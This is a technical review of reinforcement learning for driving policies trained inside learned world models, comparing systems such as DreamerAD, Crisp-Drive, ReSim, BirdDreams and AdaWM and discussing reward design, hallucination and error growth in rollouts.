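Four paths with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 get advantages of 0.78, 0.47, 0.47 and −1.72. The update uses the same clipping as PPO and mostly moves the policy away from the last path.

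If all four paths in a group get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. If one path scores 0.81 and the others 0.80, their normalized advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so a trivial difference moves the policy about as much as a collision would. Yang, Wang and colleagues say near-equal rewards are especially common in driving, because a policy trained by imitation proposes paths close to the demonstrations, and most of these score well in routine scenes. Some researchers now skip or rescale groups whose rewards barely differ, and others make sure each group covers several driving intentions.

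The reward can come from rules about collisions, road edges and progress, which take little compute but require the exact positions of everything nearby. A network can also learn to predict the reward. *IRL-VLA* (2025) trains such a network on scores from a driving benchmark, then uses it to improve the policy with PPO, without a simulator in the training loop. Errors in the network's predicted scores therefore limit how good the policy can become.

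### DreamerAD: rewards from latent states

*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, March 2026) applies GRPO to the latent states of a video model. It starts from Epona, which predicts both the next camera frame and the car's own path, and treats the path prediction as the policy to improve.

The first obstacle was speed, because Epona takes about two seconds to produce a frame by removing noise in 100 small steps. Yang, Zheng and colleagues trained it to take larger steps, using the rule that one full step must end where two half steps would. If the half steps move a latent value at rates of 4 and 2, the network learns to take the full step at a rate of 3. The step sizes used in training double until a single step turns noise into a finished latent frame. A frame then takes 0.03 seconds, and a four-second rollout of eight frames takes about a quarter of a second instead of 16 seconds.

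The candidate paths come from a library of 8,192. For each recorded scene, the researchers keep only paths that end within 10 m of the human driver's end point along the road, within 5 m to the side and within 20° of the driver's heading. From these they pick 256, spread evenly by sideways distance. They restrict the paths because the world model learned from near-expert driving, and its predictions become unreliable for paths far from those people drove.

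NAVSIM's simulator scores every candidate at each half second up to four seconds. Four of the eight terms concern safety (collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and traffic lights), and four concern progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort. A reward network then learns to predict these scores from the path and the imagined latent frames, so training never has to decode an image. The combined reward is

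R = log( product of the safety terms × weighted sum of the other terms )

where the safety terms also carry weights as exponents. With all exponents at 1, a cautious path with a safety product of 0.95 and a weighted sum of 0.6 scores −0.56. A fast path with 0.05 and 0.95 scores −3.05, so progress cannot make up for a likely crash. Adding up the rewards over all eight half-second marks also tells the policy roughly when a path goes wrong.

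During policy training, the policy proposes a path, the algorithm selects a group of library paths near it, the world model simulates each one, and GRPO compares their rewards. The loss still includes the distance to the human's path, along with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy.

On NAVSIM v2, the overall score rose from 85.1 to 87.7. Collision avoidance improved from 97.1 to 98.0 and staying on the road from 95.7 to 97.2, while progress fell from 88.6 to 87.8. Yang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the lost progress to putting safety first. On the older NAVSIM v1, however, progress rose from 80.4 to 83.1 along with the safety scores, so the trade-off does not seem to be general. In three of their four illustrated scenes, the original policy drove into stationary vehicles ahead, and the retrained one stopped behind them.

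The reward network evidently uses the imagined frames, because half of the gain disappeared when they came from the original Epona run with a single step, which blurs them. The score was then 86.4. Using more sampling steps than the single trained one made no difference, with scores of 87.7, 87.8 and 87.7 for one, four and 16 steps. Sampling random paths around the policy's own, instead of choosing from the library, gave jerky candidates and a score of 86.6.

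These numbers are harder to interpret without a comparison to GRPO trained directly on the simulator's scores. NAVSIM's simulator had already scored the library paths for the training scenes, so that comparison would not have needed a world model. The best argument for the learned reward is that labels for 20% of the data were enough to reach 87.5, which suggests that it carries over to scenes the simulator never scored. The policy also trained on the benchmark's own scoring rules, so some of its gain on that benchmark is expected, even on new scenes.

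DreamerAD has a more basic limit in addressing covariate shift. Each rollout follows one path that the algorithm chose at the start, and the policy never replans from an imagined frame. The policy therefore learns which plans end badly when they start from positions a human driver reached, but it gets no practice at steering out of a bad position that an earlier plan put it in.

### Training on generated camera images

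In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, published in November 2026, the policy plans again from the consequences of its own actions. It receives camera images and outputs a path. A controller and a simple motion model then calculate where the car ends up, and the world model generates the next images from there. PPO updates the policy and the value network. The description of the training includes no updates to the world model, which apparently stays frozen. It also doesn't give the length of the training rollouts.

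The reward does not depend on the generated images. The simulator calculates it from the car's pose, the lane markings and the positions of obstacles, as a weighted sum of these terms:

- progress, as the distance covered along the car's heading, capped at 5 m and divided by 5
- the share of the car's four corners that lie on drivable road
- a penalty for a short time to collision, which is 0 at three seconds or more and −1 at 1.5 seconds or less
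- −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road badly
- a penalty for exceeding limits on speed, acceleration, turning rate and jerk

The weights are not public. The score is computed from geometry, so a strange-looking frame can't produce a false reward by itself, but it can still mislead the policy about what is in front of it.

A world model can only simulate a crash convincingly if it has learned what crashes look like. Xiaomi's team therefore added simulated accidents to the model's training data. They reran CARLA routes while disturbing the behavior of either the car itself or a vehicle placed nearby, and used video generators to add hazards to 10,000 ordinary driving clips. This supplies the bad driving that Chang and colleagues' MILO depends on, without real crashes. The simulators and video generators limit how realistic the accidents are.

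The team tested the policy on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes that it had not trained on. Compared with the best policy trained without this stage, the number of scenes with a collision fell from 12 (1.2%) to four (0.4%), the completion rate rose from 95.2% to 96.3%, and progress stayed about the same, at 84.5% against 84.7%. If the two policies' collisions were independent, equally safe policies would show a gap in collisions at least this large about 8% of the time. The test also ran in the same world model as the training, so a policy that had learned to exploit a flaw in that model would have kept its advantage.

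In one of Xiaomi's illustrations, a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. The policy without reinforcement learning waits behind it until a car from behind runs into it, while the retrained policy drives around the stopped vehicle. The world model takes the positions of other road users as an input, and the paper does not explain how those positions respond to the car. If they replay the recording, the car behind could not have braked in response, and the policy learned to avoid a collision that a real driver would probably have prevented. Chen and colleagues openly made the same assumption in their work on vehicles that move as if on rails.

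The Chinese carmaker XPENG uses a similar set-up but has published less detail about it. XPENG (2026) announced in April that the first version of its world model, X-World, was already part of its production workflow for online reinforcement learning. In November, *X-World 1.6* (2026) reported that the new training workflow had run from end to end and that the company's road testers had noticed better driving. The paper gives no road-test figures, and the testers' impressions are weak evidence because the testers may have known which version they were driving.

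For the method, the XPENG team refers readers to RoXDrive, a research system from September 2026 that shares some authors with the team. RoXDrive keeps the world model frozen and rewards safety, progress, comfort and staying centered in the lane. The team says RoXDrive does not describe the company's in-house training, so any results from it can't replace the missing road figures. The length of the training rollouts is not public either. X-World 1.6 can generate more than 30 seconds of video, but it may not accurately restore parts of the scene that have been hidden for a long time. A policy that waits behind a lorry for 20 seconds could therefore pull out into a generated road that differs from the one it saw before.

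*X-World 1.6* used reinforcement learning on the world model itself, to make its video follow the commanded movement more closely. Another network estimated the car's movement from the generated video, and the reward was how well this estimate matched the command. Optimizing this reward alone led to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure. Adding a second reward for visual quality stabilized the training. A learned reward for driving can be hacked in the same way, and so can the hand-tuned mixtures of rewards in common use. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that a combined score can rise because the policy exploits one easy component.

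Generating images also takes a lot of compute. XPENG's system produces 0.32 seven-camera observations per second on each accelerator chip, so a machine with four chips would need about nine days to generate a million. DreamerAD generates a latent frame in 0.03 seconds, but it uses a different chip and each frame represents about a quarter as many pixels as an XPENG observation.

Freezing the world model keeps a poor policy from corrupting it, but also keeps it from learning about the new states the policy reaches. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, a robotics system covered in the survey, therefore adds the updated policy's rollouts to the world model's training data. Doing the same for a driving model would require drives by the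 new policy, which are safe only in a simulator. Wang and colleagues recommend allowing policy updates only where the model has support for its predictions. They also describe a robotics method, WoVR, that starts each rollout from a key frame, so errors have less time to build up.

### Imagined rollouts followed by CARLA

Researchers working in CARLA combined world models with reinforcement learning before the video-based systems appeared. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) describes Think2Drive (2024) as the first driving system to do so successfully. Think2Drive trained its policy in latent rollouts for dense, difficult traffic. Methods of this kind typically relied on privileged information, such as the exact positions of other vehicles, which a real car's cameras don't provide. *Raw2Drive* (2025) addresses this with two world models. It first trains one on privileged information together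 with a planner, then aligns a second, which receives raw sensor data, with the first.

*Crisp-Drive* (Han, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a driving policy in both a learned world model and the CARLA simulator. The world model learns from CARLA recordings and then stays frozen. PPO trains the policy on 100,000 imagined three-second episodes, with rewards that the model predicts from the latent state. The reward rises when the car passes a checkpoint or arrives. It falls with time, with distance from the lane center beyond 0.5 m, and with the car's speed in a collision. The policy then drives each scenario six times in CARLA, and GRPO compares the total rewards of the six drives.

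Changing the weights on these terms lets a single policy drive in a conservative, moderate or aggressive style. The researchers compared several ways of continuing after the imagined stage, using the Bench2Drive routes in CARLA.

| Training after the imagined stage | Driving score | Routes driven successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 49.1% |
| More PPO | 67.8 | 51.1% |
| PPO on the total reward of each drive | 73.3 | 55.4% |
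| GRPO without a penalty for leaving the starting policy | 80.5 | 60.2% |
| Full GRPO | 84.1 | 63.2% |

The CARLA stage could help for three reasons. It replaces the world model's predictions with the simulator's physics and traffic. It also scores whole drives, so the reward reflects decisions whose bad results appear after five seconds. And because each group of drives shares one style and one scenario, GRPO removes differences in scale between the rewards for different styles. The table mainly supports this last explanation, since normalizing rewards within groups accounts for about 11 of the 19 points. No variant uses GRPO inside the frozen world model, so the table can't show how much the policy gained from correcting that model's errors. That experiment would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the environment.

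The 19-point gain probably overstates the benefit as well. The starting score of 65.1 is almost the same as the 65.2 that Han and colleagues report elsewhere for a plainer world model, while the 84.1 is for the complete system. With the plainer model throughout, adding GRPO raised the score by 13 points, to 78.6. Improving only the world model, without the CARLA stage, helped nearly as much. The score rose by eight points when the model used more of its own history to keep long rollouts consistent, and by ten when it learned which road users mattered to the car.

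The driving score also depended on the length of the imagined rollouts. It was 77.1 with 1.5 seconds, 84.1 with three, 88.4 with 4.5 and 86.2 with six. Longer rollouts include more of the consequences of the policy's actions, but at some point the model's accumulated errors seem to outweigh this benefit. Han and colleagues chose three seconds to save computation, although 4.5 seconds scored higher. Since 84.1 is the score of the full system, the policies trained with other lengths presumably went through the CARLA stage as well. If so, driving in the simulator afterwards did not make up for rollouts that were too short.

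Reinforcement learning is not far ahead of imitation in these results. In the same comparison, Transfuser++, an imitation-trained policy that also uses lidar, scored 80.9 and drove 62.6% of the routes successfully, less than one percentage point below Crisp-Drive's success rate. Raw2Drive scored 71.4 with a success rate of 50.2%. The survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues lists a higher score of 88.3 for MAPLE, which trains in latent rollouts that include several road users.

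Han and colleagues also put the policy on a small, low-speed automated vehicle and ran 180 trials with oncoming vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles and turns. The policy succeeded in 166 and collided in seven. The trials show that a policy trained in CARLA can work with real cameras at low speed. Because no other policy drove the same trials, they don't show whether the imagined stage or the CARLA stage made that possible.

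## When the world model itself is wrong

A policy trained on a world model's rollouts learns from the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. The world model is also subject to covariate shift, because it learned from recordings of careful driving. A policy in training brakes late, swerves and follows too closely, so the model has to predict the results of actions that its recordings hardly contain.

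### Recordings in which every close call ends well

More hours of ordinary driving would not fill this gap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this problem survivorship bias. Crashes are rare, and drivers nearly always escape the dangerous moments that are recorded. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 moments in which a car closes quickly on a stopped lorry, and the driver brakes in time in every one. These recordings are equally consistent with the rule that braking stops the car and the rule that cars never hit lorries. Only recordings of drivers who failed to brake could show which rule is right.

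Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested Vista and GEM, two world models that generate driving video, on dashcam footage from just before 100 real accidents. Each prediction started half a second to two seconds before impact and used the path the car actually took. The models often generated a future without the collision.

The team then trained its own model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, of which 6,194 showed a crash. The training loss gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users, because a crash can begin in a small part of the frame. This model predicted imminent collisions more faithfully. Because a model trained this way could learn that dashcam footage ends in a crash, the researchers also tested it on 50 collision-free clips from the accident collection, and they describe its rate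 of false collisions as relatively low. The accident videos carry no record of the car's movement, so the researchers had to estimate it from the images, which probably limits how precisely the model learns the effects of steering.

### Kinds of hallucination

Researchers call a prediction hallucinated when it looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, distinguish three kinds, each arising in a different part of the model:

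- Perceptual hallucination arises in the compressor, before the model predicts anything. The compressor replaces an unfamiliar scene with the closest familiar one. In one maze game, the player and the goal came back in the right places, but the walls belonged to a different maze from the training data. On a road, an overturned lorry might come back as an upright one.
- Action-marginalized hallucination means that the prediction hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang test for it by shuffling the actions among examples. If the model's error rises by less than 10%, they count the action as ignored. The weak response to steering that comma.ai corrected with guidance is a milder form of this fault.
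- Scene-diverging hallucination happens during a rollout, when the model generates something physically impossible. In the game Pong, for example, the ball jumped back into play after a point.

Driving adds a case that spans these categories. A model can move the camera correctly for every steering command and still show the driver behind continuing at a constant speed after the car cuts in. Such a model predicts the action's effect on the view but not its effect on other people.

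Hansen and Wang's measurements come from simulated robots and games, not driving. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of video from 210 tasks, and looked for warning signs that can be measured without knowing the true outcome. Three such signs are how much a predicted frame changes when the compressor decodes and re-encodes it, how much the prediction shifts between denoising steps, and how much it varies with the random starting noise. After dividing by the amount of motion in the scene, each had a rank correlation with the actual rollout error of about 0.80 in absolute value, over 9,000 held-out sequences.

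They conclude that hallucination depends mainly on which states and actions the training data cover. On ten tasks the model had never seen, its rollouts were less accurate than a video that repeated the last frame. Adding fifty recorded attempts per task largely fixed the images, but how much the new data helped with control depended on how the team had collected it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a planner using the model scored 0.276 without new data and 0.228 with data from random actions. It scored 0.325 when the system had sought out the states with the strongest warning signs, and 0.362 with recordings of either an expert policy or human players. Each score is based on only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

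The compressor may be the smallest problem for driving. An existing compressor from a large video generator reproduced the unseen tasks as well as the familiar ones, and many driving models start from such generators. Gaps in the recorded actions are harder to close, because a pretrained video generator has not learned how the particular car responds to steering.

### Errors that grow along a rollout

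Small errors matter more in a rollout because each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose a model generates five frames a second for a car at 15 m/s, and each frame turns the car 0.1° too far. The heading error grows steadily, and the sideways error grows roughly with the square of the time. The generated car is 8 cm too far to the side after one second and 63 cm after three, which is most of the distance to the lane line.

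*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors grow with video length in a video world model for robot arms. The score for visual difference between generated and real frames, on which 0 means identical, rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512. The model kept the first real frame as an input throughout, and in a smaller test, removing that frame raised the 512-frame score from 0.091 to 0.133.

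The cause resembles the self-induced shift of a driving policy. One remedy is noise augmentation, which comma.ai uses. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to DAgger. It first trains a driving world model on real histories, then has the model rebuild each history from noisy versions of the real frames. The rebuilt history contains the model's own mistakes, but the training target is still the real next frame, so the model learns to continue correctly from a flawed history. Unlike DAgger, this needs no expert, because the recording already contains the correct next frame.

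### How a policy exploits the errors

Reinforcement learning in a learned world model tends to steer a policy toward errors that overestimate reward. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a small example. A policy almost always takes action 1, which eventually leads to a reward of 1 per step. Action 2 leads to a region with only negative rewards, but the policy takes it so rarely that errors about that region barely affect the model's training loss. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there. The best policy inside the model therefore always takes action 2, and does worse in the real environment than the original policy.

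Smaller errors can also cause problems if the planner searches widely enough. Suppose 100 candidate paths are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average. With ten candidates, it will be about 1.5 too high. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for planners that choose among candidate maneuvers while driving. A planner that keeps to familiar maneuvers can trust the predictions but can hardly improve on the recorded driving. If it searches further, it tends to choose the maneuvers the model overrates.

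Survivorship bias in driving data makes a world model underestimate danger. If the model rarely generates collisions, pulling out in front of a lorry appears to save time with little risk. The policy would then learn to do it, and its rising score in the model would look like progress.

Jiang and colleagues saw such a gap in their robot arm experiments. The success rate kept rising inside the world model but lagged behind in the separate simulator that served as the real environment. The gap narrowed after they updated the world model with data from the new policy.

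Limiting how far the policy can move in one update, as PPO does, is a partial defense. Delgrange and colleagues prove that a similar limit on how much each action's probability can change gives steady improvement in environments with finitely many states and actions, if the policy keeps collecting new experience. If the world model is frozen, the limit only slows the exploitation. When an action's probability can grow by at most 20% per update, it can still rise from 0.001 to nearly 1 in about 38 updates.

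### Shorter rollouts and better starting points

The simplest way to reduce accumulated error is to stop the rollout sooner. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the world model's uncertainty to set the rollout length during the model's training. On a simulated four-legged robot, a model trained with a fixed length of eight steps collapsed in long predictions, while the adaptive version stayed coherent for 160 steps. Policies trained in the two models showed no clear difference, so better long predictions evidently don't guarantee a better policy. Rollouts can also be too short. In driving, Han and colleagues' policy scored lower with 1.5-second rollouts than with 4.5-second ones.

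Jiang and colleagues instead begin some rollouts from real frames recorded just before the point where the robot typically fails, such as when it closes its gripper. A rollout from the start of the task would accumulate errors long before reaching that point. Adding the later starts raised the average success rate on two groups of simulated tasks from 79.7% to 82.5%. An equivalent for driving would start from real frames just before a hard braking maneuver, so that the model has to predict only the second or two that matter.

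Updating the world model gave a larger gain. The researchers trained it on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, improved the policy inside it, and then added 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. The final success rate was 82.5%, against 77.5% when all 2,500 attempts came from the original policy. The content of the new data mattered more than the amount, since increasing the original policy's data from 1,500 to 2,500 attempts had added less than two points.

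### Discounting doubtful rewards

Another approach keeps the doubtful rollouts but trusts them less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to estimate how badly a generated clip has gone wrong. Its training labels come from comparisons between generated and real clips of the same actions, covering appearance, depth, motion and image quality. During reinforcement learning, the estimate H, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward:

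adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

With α = 0.3, a success in a clip with H = 0.5 counts as 0.85 instead of 1. On three groups of simulated robot-arm tasks, WoVR reached an average success rate of 63.7%, compared with 60.9% without the world-model update and 48.7% for the starting policy. The best α differed between groups, and Chen, Liu and colleagues chose it separately for each, which probably overstates WoVR's advantage. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 67.5% (27 of 40 trials) to 80.0% (32 of 40), but two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time.

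The formula would need to change for driving because it assumes that rewards are zero or positive, and Xiaomi's reward for a collision is −1. Multiplying that by 0.85 gives −0.85, so an uncertain crash would score higher than a certain one.

Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty usually comes from disagreement between several networks trained on the same data, as in MILO. Suppose an unusual maneuver has a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.8, while a familiar one has 0.7 and 0.1. If each maneuver's score is its reward minus λ times its uncertainty, the unusual maneuver still scores higher at λ = 0.3 (0.76 to 0.67) but lower at λ = 1 (0.2 to 0.6).

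The policy's behavior depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, λ. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025), a four-legged robot learned to walk at a commanded speed from recorded data. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model by exploiting the model's errors. With λ at 2.0 or above, the policy became too cautious. A value of 1.0 gave the best balance. Nothing suggests that 1.0 would suit a car, and finding the right value requires testing several policies outside the model.

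Researchers also disagree about what uncertainty measures. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty about the next state need not be related to the risk of a collision. In its robot example, uncertainty was high in open space, while signals from a laser distance sensor responded near walls. Similarly, when a car is heading straight for a parked lorry, the next half second is easy to predict but very dangerous. The objection is sound if engineers use an uncertainty penalty to detect collision risk. It matters less if they use the penalty to keep the policy away from states where the model's rewards are unreliable, and the reward itself accounts for collisions.

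*ExploreVLA* (2026) gives driving policies a bonus, rather than a penalty, for safe plans whose results are hard for the world model to predict. The safety score comes from NAVSIM's rules, not from the world model, so an error in the predicted image can make a plan look novel but cannot make a crash look safe. If the reward came from the world model's own predictions, the same bonus would encourage the policy to exploit the model's errors.

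### Adding bad driving on purpose

Penalties keep the policy away from states the model hasn't learned, which is a drawback for recovery training because the policy needs to practise in the unfamiliar states near the kerb. The alternative is to train the model on those states. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) adds deliberately bad driving from the CARLA simulator to real recordings, so that the model learns what happens when a car leaves the road as well as what roads look like. The training set has about 4 million clips of web driving video, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM with recorded movements, and 88,000 from CARLA. A competent program drives in part of the CARLA data, and the steering and speed are random in the rest.

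To check whether the generated video follows the commanded path, the researchers estimated the car's path from the video and measured its distance from the commanded one. They used 540 clips from Waymo's public dataset, which the model had not trained on. The error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim trained without simulated data, and 0.86 for ReSim trained with it. Real video had an error of 0.58 because the path estimate is imperfect. Adding the simulated data, which increased the number of training clips by about 2%, cut the error above 0.58 by about half.

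Those commands were paths that human drivers took. No real video of the hazardous paths exists for comparison, so the researchers asked people to judge the results. ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path, but people can only judge whether a car mounting a verge looks right. Random steering is also an imperfect substitute for a trained policy's mistakes, which tend to be small and persistent.

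A more practical test used 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving policies succeeded and the other failed. ReSim generated a video of each plan's result, and a second network, trained on CARLA's penalty scores, rated the video. The system then chose the higher-rated plan.

| Way of choosing between two plans | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always the same policy | 47.7 or 47.2 |
| Choice using Vista | 59.2 |
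| Average of the two plans | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated data | 69.7 |
| ReSim with simulated data | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Simulated bad driving therefore added 4.4 points. The complete system scored 7.3 points higher than averaging the plans, which needs no world model, but still 20 points below a perfect choice of plan. Yang, Chitta and colleagues did not train a policy inside ReSim, and they list that and faster generation as future work.

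Qu and colleagues go further by staging failures in simulation. Half-trained policies and scripted disturbances cause mistakes, and the simulation continues so that the consequences play out. An expert policy labels every state with the action it would have taken. The world model can then learn the consequences of mistakes, with the labels providing the action to take instead. At run time, a planner scores candidate maneuvers by their predicted reward minus a penalty for collision risk. The network that predicts this risk is trained under a constraint that braking harder must not raise it. The constraint probably matters because drivers brake hard when a crash is near, so a network could easily learn that braking causes crashes.

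The model also keeps learning from the planner's own driving. On CARLA's leaderboard routes, the system completed 95% of the distance, the most of any method compared, but it received an exact overhead view of the scene instead of camera images. Because this result is for the whole system, it does not separate the benefit of the staged failures from that of the planner.

### Other drivers who react

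Many driving world models, possibly including Xiaomi's, replay recorded traffic, so a policy trained in them can learn to avoid crashes that real drivers would have prevented. It can also fail to learn that an aggressive move forces other drivers to brake.

Seo and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, built BirdDreams to predict the traffic's movements itself. It generates two videos together, a camera view and a simple overhead drawing of roads and vehicles. Training used about 670 hours of driving with labeled maps and vehicle positions, but at run time the model needs only one camera image. It works in short chunks:

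1. The model generates an overhead drawing from the camera image.
2. For each point on the car's commanded path, a program shifts and rotates the latest drawing to show how the scene would look if nothing else moved.
3. Two linked networks, one for each view, generate the next chunk of video. The shifted drawing guides them, but the other vehicles are free to move differently.
4. The last drawing in the chunk becomes the starting point for the next one.

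The overhead view makes steering easier to represent. Each drawing covers a square 69 m wide and is 480 pixels across, so moving the car by 1 m always shifts the road by about 7 pixels. In the camera view, moving 1 m sideways shifts a post 10 m ahead by 5.7° and one 50 m ahead by only 1.1°. The drawing also separates vehicles that hide one another in the camera image. However, it reaches only 35 m ahead, so at a combined speed of 30 m/s, an oncoming vehicle appears in it little more than a second before meeting the car.

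With the recorded path as the command, the average distance between the generated path and the real one was 35% smaller than for a camera-only model on one dataset (3.83 against 5.88) and 36% smaller on nuScenes (3.42 against 5.38). These figures are apparently in meters, which would mean that even the better model is off by about the width of a lane on average, although some of the error comes from estimating paths from video.

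To test reactions, Seo and colleagues gave BirdDreams and the camera-only model the same road map, commanded maneuvers that differed from the recordings, and had the models predict the traffic. Twenty-five people then compared pairs of videos. They preferred BirdDreams in 57% of 375 comparisons and the camera-only model in 24%, with the rest tied. They could also mark what was wrong with the video they rejected.

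| Fault in the rejected video | Camera-only model | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as vanishing cars | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% |
| No suitable reaction to other vehicles | 19% | 11% |

These are shares of all comparisons, and people rejected the camera-only model far more often. Among the rejected BirdDreams videos, about 46% lacked a suitable reaction, compared with 33% of the rejected camera-only videos. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from vehicles moving properly, and missing reactions remain the most common complaint about BirdDreams. People could only judge whether the reactions looked plausible, since nobody knows what the real drivers would have done. Seo and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on these reactions.

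### AdaWM and choosing which part to repair

When a trained system does badly in a new setting, the fault may lie in the world model, the policy or both. In *AdaWM*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) took a policy trained to turn right at a crossroads and had it turn left in similar traffic. They continued training by updating only the world model, only the policy, or each in turn. Performance dropped at first in all three cases, but recovered fastest when only the world model was updated. Approaching vehicles cross the car's path differently in a left turn, so a policy that relies on the old predictions makes bad decisions even if it follows them well.

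They also derive a bound on the loss of performance, η − η̂, where η is the expected total reward in the original task and η̂ the total in the new one:

η − η̂ ≤ (γᴷ·E_state + 2γΓ·E_dyn) / (1 − γᴷ) + Γ·E_pol · ( 4r_max / (1 − γ) + 4γ / (1 − γᴷ) )

The dynamics mismatch consists of E_state, the largest error in the predicted latent state, and E_dyn, the average distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. The policy mismatch, E_pol, is the largest distance between the old policy and the best policy for the new task. K is the number of steps the model predicts ahead, γ is the discount factor, and r_max is the largest reward. Γ is a constant that is larger when small changes in the state cause large changes in the reward or the policy's action.

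The bound is the sum of the two groups of terms, so the larger group is the better target for training. The resulting rule is to update the world model if E_dyn ≥ C₁·E_pol − C₂, and otherwise to update the policy. For γ = 0.95, K = 15 and r_max = 1, C₁ is about 25, so a given amount of policy mismatch (E_pol) adds about 25 times as much to the bound as the same amount of E_dyn.

AdaWM uses a simpler version with a single threshold, C. At each step it updates the world model if the estimated dynamics mismatch is more than C times the policy mismatch, and otherwise it updates the policy. The best policy for the new task is unknown, so the algorithm estimates the policy mismatch by how far the current policy has moved from the original one. That distance is zero when the new training begins, so the first update always goes to the world model, whatever the real cause of the mismatch. The updates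 change only a small set of weights in either network, so an hour on one GPU is enough.

Wang, Ye and colleagues trained on a right turn in moderate traffic in CARLA's Town 3, then tested on four other tasks. The policy received an overhead view of the scene. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the goal without a collision.

| Further training | Roundabout, Town 3 | Right turn, dense traffic, Town 12 | Left turn, moderate traffic, Town 3 | Left turn, dense traffic, Town 3 |
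|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 32 | 28 | 35 |
| Policy only | 72 | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| World model only | 60 | 48 | 68 | 63 |
| Each in turn | 52 | 50 | 60 | 58 |
| AdaWM, C = 5 | 82 | 66 | 72 | 70 |
| AdaWM, C = 2 | 70 | 57 | 68 | 63 |
| AdaWM, C = 100 | 45 | 46 | 43 | 32 |

The results support the distinction between the two mismatches. Updating only the world model worked better for left turns, while updating only the policy worked better for the roundabout and the right turn in another town. Further training of any kind also helped a great deal, which explains most of AdaWM's large lead over UniAD and VAD, two imitation-trained systems that received no further training.

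The selection rule is less convincing. With C = 5, AdaWM beat the best simple strategy by 3 to 10 points, but with C = 2 it did no better than that strategy on any task. The researchers describe a very large C as equivalent to updating only the policy, yet AdaWM with C = 100 scored 32% to 46%, while the policy-only version scored 61% to 72%. Either the two set-ups differ in some other way or the results vary a lot between runs. The researchers also chose C by its results on the test tasks, which favors AdaWM.

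AdaWM can update its world model or its policy only if the car drives the new task, and fails at it, during training. It therefore suits a simulator, or a setting where a new policy can do little harm. It can't repair a world model when the only available data is recordings of careful driving.

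## Teaching recovery without a learned world model

A policy trained in an inaccurate world model can learn the wrong recovery, which raises the question of whether recovery training needs such a model. The December 2025 survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, by Karkus, Igl and colleagues, sorts closed-loop training methods by three choices. The training actions can come from the policy's own rollouts or from an expert's recorded drives with deliberate disturbances. The environment's response to those actions can come from the real world, a conventional simulator or a learned world model. The policy can then learn from imitation, rewards or both.

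comma.ai, for example, combines policy rollouts, generated video and imitation, while Xiaomi keeps the rollouts and the video but trains on rewards. The rival methods differ mainly in the second choice. They calculate the car's motion from equations and get the view of the road from something other than a prediction network. This restricts the other choices too, because a simulator that draws good images only near a recorded drive can't let a poor policy wander freely.

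### Perturbed demonstrations

The oldest approach alters the recordings. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes two methods for camera policies. One adds images from cameras mounted to the side and adjusts the steering labels as if the car had drifted there. The other injects noise into the expert's controls and trains only on the expert's corrections, so the policy learns to steer back without learning to veer away.

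In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) developed a more elaborate version at Waymo. Their policy received an overhead drawing of the road, with other vehicles as boxes, and learned from about 60 days of human driving. To create a recovery example, they took a recorded path, moved the car at its midpoint by up to 0.5 m along each axis and turned it by up to 60°. They then fitted a smooth curve through the start, the moved point and the end. The second half of the curve shows how to return to the lane. They discarded curves that were too tight to drive, and gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

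Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept some altered paths that hit other vehicles or left the road. Additional loss terms penalized overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users or off-road areas. Human recordings contain no collisions, so without the altered paths these terms would have had little effect after early training.

They then started the car on a curve with 20 combinations of position, heading and speed. The cloned policy never recovered. Policies trained with perturbations recovered in the half of the cases with lower speeds, and in all 20 when the imitation loss also had less weight. The loss of Popov and colleagues has the same tension between imitation and recovery.

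The weakness of this approach is that someone has to guess what the policy's mistakes will look like. The altered examples move the car at most 0.5 m, but the half-degree heading error from the earlier example carries it past that distance in about four seconds. Before the filter for tight curves, if the altered headings are uniform within ±60°, only about one in 30 is within 2° of the original. Yet errors of under two degrees accounted for many of the failed turns that Gao and colleagues examined. A different car, or a better policy, would need different settings.

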